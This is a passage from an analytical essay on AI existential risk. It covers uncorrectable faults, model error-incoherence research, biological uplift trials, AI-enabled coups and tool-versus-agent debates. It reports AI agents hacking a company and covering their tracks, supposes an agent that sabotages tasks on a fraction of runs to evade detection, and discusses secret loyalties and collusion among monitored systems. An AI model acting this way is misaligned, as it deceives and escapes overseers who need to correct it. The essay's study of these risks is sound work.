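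Real reviews are rarely independent, which makes passive faults more dangerous than the table suggests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a program from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so this input partly revealed the answer in the test data. Repeating the same test would not have exposed the fault.

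A fault can become harder to detect even when the system does nothing to hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every decision an AI system makes often ends up approving them without real scrutiny. A long run of uneventful approvals could make a reviewer steadily less alert, and so more likely to miss the fault.

Adaptation does not require a goal either. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The population evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to do the things that sped up their replication only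 some of the time, so some still passed. The organisms adapted without wanting to survive, because the test removed only the fast replicators it could detect.

That result is a problem for premise 2, which says that strongly goal-directed AI is the only AI-related cause that keeps resisting correction. A developer who repeatedly alters a model until it passes a safety test could produce the same effect even if the model had no objective.

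### How a fault without a goal can escape

Sometimes the harm is done before anyone can review the failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber suspended its tests and later sold the unit, whose safety culture Narayanan and Kapoor call notoriously lax. Those steps may have protected other pedestrians, but not the one who was killed. Lessons from an accident can only prevent later harm, so they are useful only if there is a later occasion to apply them.

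Carlsmith's example of a failure that could not be corrected afterwards is the escape of an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. He writes that engineers need not design a bridge to withstand a nuclear attack, but that a facility storing such a virus should withstand one. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities far from comforting. If a weakly agentic system ran such a laboratory, one bad enough mistake could be impossible to correct even though the system had no persistent goals.

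Dependence can keep a known fault in place. No AI system is a clear example yet, but fossil fuels are. They still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, decades after scientists established that burning them warms the climate, because giving them up suddenly would stop most transport and much food production. AI could become hard to remove, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Such a factory could not easily have gone back to steam. Similarly, a tax office that reorganised its work around AI and let its staff's old skills lapse could not collect taxes if it switched the system off. It is debatable whether the office would still control the system, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control* that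 even extensive discussions of losing control do not first establish what control is.

However, dependence on a system does more to stop people from abandoning it than from repairing it. In the 2000s, worms spread widely partly because so many of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows. Few users could abandon Windows, but programmers could and did patch it. Dependence could lead to an existential catastrophe only if people could neither repair nor replace the faulty system before the damage became permanent.

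Many small faults can also compound. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Investigators suspect that automated high-frequency trading played a part. If many programs each sell when prices fall, every sale can trigger more selling by the others, and an engineer who checked the programs one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which address this market-wide fault by pausing trading after a sharp fall.

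Carlsmith describes a slower version, in which each company's decision to release a risky system adds little to the total danger, much as each emitter of carbon dioxide adds little to climate change. The company gets the profit but bears only a tiny part of the risk. Theorists of accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment extend this reasoning to whole societies.

Finally, people may want to leave the fault alone. Social media companies use a kind of AI to choose what appears in each user's feed, and critics blame these systems for many social harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies gave safety too little weight, that competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on recommendations even more, and that regulators were slow to act. Tracing a teenager's unhappiness to a feed is much harder than tracing a car crash to a faulty car, and researchers still disagree about how much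 harm the feeds do, so a company with money at stake can easily delay a fix. The resistance to correction that premise 1 requires is present here, but it comes from a capable human business protecting its income, since the feed has no goals of its own.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to correct most AI failures in time. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

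Part of their reasoning is that even quickly invented methods take time to affect much, because companies have to turn them into products, and workers and institutions have to change their habits. The two had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is better evidence of how adoption began than of its present speed.

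If adoption is slow, people have more chances to find a fault while the harm is still small. Organisations can insist on a good record in minor tasks before they trust a system with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction so literally that it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. Competition sometimes rewards caution too. Among self-driving car companies, the careful Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. But slow adoption also gives organisations time to become dependent on a system before a hidden fault appears.

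For failures that are not prevented, the essay recommends *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm while maintaining essential functions. Engineers can give each program access only to what it needs and make it default to a safe state when something breaks. Governments can fund early-warning systems and stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Much of this would help whether the cause was an accident, a criminal or a scheming AI, so its usefulness does not depend on correctly predicting how agentic AI will become.

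The essay is optimistic, but it explicitly leaves out military AI. It also concedes that a company might be so large that its failure could "take down civilization with it", and gives the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them.

Several replies deny that the history of technology is a good guide to AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make any calculation about what AI cannot do irrelevant. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the best and wisest he has read on AI, but asks what follows if it is wrong. He notes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".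 *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is persuasive for harms that come from adoption. A drug regulator does not have to approve medicines faster just because the model that designs them has improved. The argument is much less persuasive for harms that need nobody's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the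 technology, which is slow. Safety from misuse then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society is. They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission is important because a review can't correct faults if nobody carries it out. But Kapoor and Narayanan also think recent events support their view that problems will become visible early, because the misbehaving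 agents were bad at covering their tracks and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence that correction works, though the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

### Muddle or a wrong goal

How well correction works also depends on what kind of failures AI will produce. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose errors serve no purpose. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

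*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question has only bias, while a model whose answers scatter among the options has a lot of variance. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes and still become more incoherent. If bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.30 to 0.08, total error drops by three quarters, but incoherence rises from 75 to 80 percent.

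Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The models answered questions on science, general knowledge and safety, and the researchers also had models fix bugs in real software. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain only part of this, because when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

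Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving toward it consistently.

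Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The finding about long tasks is fairly strong because it appeared in very different settings. But the evidence doesn't fully support the forecast, because all the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that if developers specify a bad objective, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as models improve.

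High variance can also come from a system that is agentic only some of the time, so it doesn't show that failures are harmless confusion. Suppose an agent sabotages its task deliberately and skilfully on 5 percent of runs and behaves perfectly on the rest. If sabotage counts as 1 and success as 0, the average result is 0.05, so bias² is 0.0025 and variance is 0.0475. By this measure, 95 percent of the agent's error is incoherent.

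If failures turn out to be mostly inconsistent errors, some of them will be easy to correct. When several of o4-mini's answers to a question were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But as Hägele and colleagues note, this is impractical when a system acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. For example, averaging more answers would not restore a database that an agent had already deleted.

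### Whether an accident could be existential

The worst industrial accidents have done terrible but limited harm. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and it ended when the gas dispersed. The harm from an AI accident would also be limited by what the system controlled, which is Carlsmith's point about existing power. So the danger depends partly on how much control people give these systems. If an incoherent system ran one city's payments, power and water, its failure could be a disaster there. If copies of it ran these services everywhere and failed together, the result could be a civilization-scale catastrophe, though the survivors could still switch the copies off and rebuild.

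Permanent disempowerment is a much less likely result of incoherent behavior. Taking and keeping control of a society requires many coordinated actions, and a system that drifts off course on long tasks is badly suited to that. Accidental extinction is easier to imagine, because a single error could cause it if the means of destruction were already in place. A system that misread a radar signal might start a nuclear war, and one that mislabelled a sample might release an engineered pathogen. But most nuclear wars and most pathogens would leave survivors, so extinction would also require an unusually lethal weapon or a series of further failures.

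This makes military systems and high-security laboratories more important than the average AI product. Most of the evidence that people correct failures in time comes from cars, hospitals and consumer software, where accidents are small enough to survive and happen often enough for people to learn from them.

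## Human actors who supply the goals

The most obvious gap in premise 2 is that it leaves out people who use AI to do harm. If a person supplies the goal and the persistence, AI might only have to supply the skill, so tool-like AI could be enough for a catastrophe.

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some technologies could kill everyone, or put nearly everyone permanently under someone else's control.
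2. AI will speed up the development of these technologies and let more people use them.
3. Some people would use them for those ends, or would risk those outcomes for the sake of something else.
4. None of this requires AI that has goals of its own.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* collects several versions of this reasoning, which differ in what AI contributes. In one version, AI makes engineered plagues and other dangerous inventions arrive sooner, so humanity has less time to prepare. AI Impacts also lists the obvious reply that AI should speed up research on protection too.

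Another version of the argument is that AI could remove the need for many workers. Large projects have always needed them, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as genocide. If AI does the work, a few people can go ahead without the rest. This version is harder to answer, because even AI that helps everyone equally removes an obstacle that only unpopular projects faced. But AI Impacts observes that the argument does not show how strong this effect is.

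### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to require scarce materials and large industrial plants, but nobody knew that before physicists worked out the details. If an individual could have made them from common materials, it is hard to see how cities would have survived.

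Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and states cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

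Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. That would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it, so his argument needs a further step to show a risk of existential catastrophe.

He also describes technologies that would tempt powerful states to strike first. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers war the greatest danger among the human-caused AI disasters he surveys. He rates it high in severity and moderate in plausibility, though he says his ratings are based on intuition. War can already cause mass destruction, and AI could make war more likely by automating military command or by making it seem that everything depends on winning an arms race. However, the arguments about misuse that are specific to AI mostly concern groups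 too small to fight a war.

### Attempts, willingness and success

For attacks by small groups, the expected number of successes is a product of three factors:

*successes = capable actors × share willing to try × chance that an attempt succeeds*

The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that one capable actor in a million would try to cause a global catastrophe in a given decade.

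| Scenario | Capable actors | Attempts per decade | Chance of success | Successes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50,000 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.001 |
| AI widens access | 5 million | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| AI widens access and improves attacks | 5 million | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| AI widens access and improves defences | 5 million | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die, which is a common objection, but the table already accounts for this. If one person in a million is willing, that is reassuring when 50,000 people have the ability, but much less so when 5 million do. In the last row, defenders stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, yet successful attacks are still ten times as common as before AI.

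Ability and willingness are probably related, though the formula treats them as unrelated. People who spend a decade training as virologists tend to have careers and families to lose, and few join apocalyptic movements. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring on the end of the world and had money and scientifically trained members, but it lacked the ability to carry out a deadly biological attack, and its attempts in the 1990s killed nobody. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If AI made skill available without the years of training, ability would no longer be concentrated among people with good reasons not to misuse it.

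Greater laboratory skill may not raise the danger proportionally, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood. This makes sense if an attack also requires a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police.

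### Uplift trials

Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much AI improves what people can do. Early tests found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet on questions about biological threats. An exercise by the research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference in how workable people's attack plans were with and without AI.

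*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, held in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

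So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though it appears to show no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through almost every task, though both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

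Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical backgrounds did programming tasks under one condition or the other. Novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The sample was small, and participants knew which condition they were in, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

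The gap between the two studies is usually explained by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and cannot easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that this explains only part of the gap. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. The review found that only 29 of those 56 had followed a plan that could have worked. The others had often gone wrong because the AI gave them bad advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded.

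So a substantial part of the failure happened before manual skill mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused it. In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a defence, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. However, the organisers of the 2025 trial removed some of the real difficulties by providing a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing.

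There is still little direct evidence about newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical project with either the company's new model or a rival, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

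### Assessments by companies and governments

The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more for existential risk and will come first, so novices may be the wrong people to study. A known pathogen can cause a terrible outbreak, but an attacker would probably need a new one to threaten civilization, and creating it would take specialists.

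Anthropic uses a similar distinction to decide how dangerous its models are. A model reaches the company's CB-1 level if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic wrote that the decision for the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

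The November 2026 version, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of its tests, in which teams used the model on demanding research projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody has said what score would have changed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, raises the related concern that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human labour.

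According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the head of Britain's security service, MI5, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The government's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a full design task.

There is some evidence about who might try. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that no law required the company to act. Research that could support a weapon can also have an innocent purpose, so the five cases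 may not all have been attempts to develop one. But the users were scientists, which fits the argument that experts deserve more attention than novices.

### Seizing power without soldiers

A person who wants to rule the world would not want a plague that kills everyone. Tyrants have historically depended on other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and fire on crowds. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

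*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. It describes three dangers. Heads of state or company executives could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others, including armies, then adopt. And a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The plotters would not have to defeat the whole army, because many past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

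The numbers are almost the reverse of those in the biological case. Very few people are in a position to seize a powerful country with AI, perhaps a few dozen political leaders, generals and executives. But the desire for power is far more common than the desire for human extinction, especially among people who have worked hard to gain power. If 40 people had the opportunity and one in 40 would take it, we would expect one attempt, the same as if a million people were capable and one in a million was willing.

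Because the possible plotters are few, they are easier to watch. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful capabilities. They also want legal limits on how armies and governments use AI. But the people who would have to adopt these measures include the ones the measures are meant to restrain.

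### Which kind of misuse could be existential

It is easier to see how a biological attack could cause mass death than how it could cause extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, and European society recovered. A designed pathogen might be far worse, but to cause extinction it would have to reach remote islands, isolated research stations and people who sealed themselves off once they heard the news. It would also have to defeat vaccines and other countermeasures, which AI may help scientists develop faster. That help makes extinction harder to cause, though it would come too late against a pathogen that spread everywhere before anyone noticed it. In the table above, if one successful attack in a hundred caused extinction and the other 99 were catastrophes from which survivors could rebuild, wider access would produce an extinction risk of about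 one in a thousand per decade.

A seizure of power would have to be global and permanent to count as catastrophic. A coup in one country is neither, and rival states with their own AI and nuclear weapons would resist a regime that tried to expand. Martin rates stable global totalitarianism as potentially very severe but low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism is much more likely.

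But a regime that did become global would fit the definition closely. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, subordinates switched sides, the population revolted or a foreign army invaded. A global government would have no foreign enemies. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and informers, they would not switch sides, and they could go on to obey a chosen successor. A handful of people would still be in charge, but everyone else would have lost any say in the future. For this reason, Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Seizing power is therefore the kind of misuse that better meets the definition, though it would probably kill fewer people.

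Fear of biological attack could also make tyranny more likely. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world includes surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual from using a black-ball technology, and he recognises that the same surveillance would help a despot. Martin describes a scenario in which governments introduce surveillance because they really need it against terrorists, then gradually extend it to other purposes.

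### Misuse of less agentic AI

Weak agency could make misuse easier in one respect. A strongly goal-directed system that cared about human welfare might refuse to help an attacker, or even warn someone, whereas a system with no goals has no reason of its own to object. Any refusal has to come from training or the developer's filters. Anthropic, for example, gives the public a version of its best model with strong biology safeguards and offers vetted organisations a more permissive version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

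Such safeguards are useful but imperfect. Nearly 90 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Even a careful company can leave its filters off by mistake. According to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run contractor chats without these filters for 11 months. People who download a model and run it themselves can often remove its safeguards altogether.

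In other respects, weak agency makes misuse harder. Someone who uses a tool-like system has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and decide what to do next, and novices are bad at this. In many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, AI models working alone did better than novices working with them, so the novices were holding the AI back. A more agentic system would need less from its user. Scaffolding has a similar effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that it can raise a system's biological capability above that of the bare model and unlock help that the model alone would refuse to give.

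The difference matters most for seizures of power. Tool-like AI could read everyone's messages for signs of dissent, which once took an army of informers. But a machine that replaces a soldier has to hold a building against people who are trying to get it back, and one that replaces a senior official has to manage a department for years. Such systems would be strongly goal-directed at work, even if their goals came from a dictator. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore shows mainly that AI could be dangerous without being misaligned, which is different from showing that it could be dangerous without being agentic. (Whether a person and the tools they direct together count as one agent is a separate matter.)

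If all advanced AI were weakly agentic, would-be tyrants would still need many human helpers, any of whom might refuse. This limit would hinder a biological attacker much less if the attacker already had a laboratory and some training. Weak agency would therefore protect most against seizures of power, which might be permanent, and least against biological attacks, which usually leave survivors.

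It would also reduce a danger that the two kinds of takeover share. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and cannot easily use humans to keep those systems under control. If the systems turned out to have other goals, the plotter would already have carried out most of an AI takeover.

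## Assembling agents from tools, software and people

Someone who uses a tool-like AI system to pursue a goal can have a short program manage each step. The program and the AI model together can then pursue a goal that the model does not hold.

### How the loop works

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants its pages to load in under two seconds. A language model can suggest ways to do this, but it cannot touch the shop's computers and keeps nothing once it has answered. Scaffolding fills both gaps:

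1. The owner writes down the objective and gives the software a list of permitted actions, such as measuring loading times and editing the site's code.
2. The software sends both to the model and asks for a plan and a first step.
3. The model answers that large images are the likely cause and that the first step is to measure them.
4. The software takes the measurement and adds the result to a log.
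5. The software sends the objective, the list and the whole log back to the model and asks what to do next.
6. The cycle repeats until the pages load fast enough or the computing budget runs out.

| What the job needs | Where it is | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| An objective | A line of text that the owner wrote | There is nothing to work toward |
| Judgement about the next step | The model | The software has nothing to run |
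| Memory | The log | Every step starts from scratch |
| Power to act | Passwords and permissions in the software | The owner gets only advice |
| Persistence | The instruction to repeat | Work stops after one answer |

The persistent goal belongs to the assembly rather than to the model. The owner could switch to a rival company's model halfway through the project, and the work would continue because the new model would read the same objective and log. The owner could also give the original model an entirely different task by rewriting one line of text.

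The definition of *functional agency* in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) explains why the assembly counts as an agent. A system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat fails the last two conditions. A language model alone does better but still ranks low, because it has learned mostly correlations between prompts and responses. Tools let it observe the effects of its actions. If compressing the images does not help, the system will see that in the log and change its next step.

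A system with functional agency chooses only the means, and a person sets the goal. Functional agency also comes in degrees. A loop that runs for an hour with two permitted actions is weakly agentic at most, while one that runs for months with a bank account and broad permissions could be strongly goal-directed.

### Tool AI and its critics

The debate over whether AI could remain a tool began before language models could do any of this. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but has no goal that it could advance by tricking a driver who prefers another road.

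Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers could make nearly all existing software do either, so he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. He also considered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe agents, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

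Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered that the harmless-sounding ending hides much of the difficulty. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* points out that a chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. Someone has to decide what makes a good explanation, and a system that scores explanations by their effect on users may manipulate them. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally waits for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person would take too long or add too little.

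The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself is an unusually powerful resource for a user who asks it for the best plan, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. This only requires the tool to rank plans accurately and the user to follow the top one. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything.

The fullest case against tool AI comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about processes in which only some steps get faster:

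*overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)*

Here *h* is the share of the original time that the human takes, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

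The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose a system has to find the load at which a beam cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random loads would take on the order of a thousand tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take only ten, because each test halves the range. Gwern adds that AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

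The market argument is the stronger one. Gwern's definition of agency includes even a network's choice of which part of an image to process. Such choices make a system more capable, but a system can make them without seeking any outcome in the outside world, let alone over long periods. The beam tester is efficient, and gaining power would not help it. So his evidence shows that the best AI will make many choices, but not that it will be strongly goal-directed.

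### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services* as an alternative to both the single tool and the single agent. Each service performs a limited task with limited resources and time, and together the services can do anything an artificial general intelligence could do, including develop new services. For example, an excellent translation system might need broad knowledge of the world, but trying to gain power over the world would only slow down its translation.

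Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let AI guide missiles and trade shares, because reaction time decides who wins. But he expects leaders to keep making strategic decisions themselves, since the stakes are higher and speed matters less. A system that could choose an excellent strategy could also offer several for a person to choose from. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan, yet it provides for an almost immediate response. A person can therefore set the direction of a fast system without approving each action.

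He does not claim in his report that such a world would be safe. Services linked together might start to behave like an agent, and some people would probably build systems to make as much money as possible. He sees most of the dangerous agency in the human organisations that use AI services. He expects these organisations to pursue resources and self-preservation vigorously, even though the services themselves would not.

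The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler and came away sceptical. His main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

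Ngo also doubted that people would stay in charge. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value, a danger Drexler acknowledged. Something also has to assign work to the services. That overseer would need broad knowledge and long episodes to monitor complicated plans, which would make it closely resemble the agent the model was supposed to avoid.

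Even if services came first, Ngo thought researchers should concentrate on agents because agents are more dangerous. As an illustration, cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths. But the comparison depends on how hard each reduction is to achieve.

Drexler has continued to defend the approach. His November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argued that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved creatures. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) calls intelligence a resource, and in effect answers the objection about the overseer by dividing up its job. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out pieces of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, and monitors look for problems.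 Human institutions already send spacecraft to the Moon this way, without anyone understanding the whole project. Drexler thinks collusion among the components would be difficult because many of them are assigned to criticise the others.

This shows how someone could arrange powerful systems safely, but it is less clear why everyone would. The forum post *how and why to read drexler on ai* recommends Drexler's work but, according to a summary, criticizes him for saying too little about when people might still want agents.

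### What has happened to the predictions

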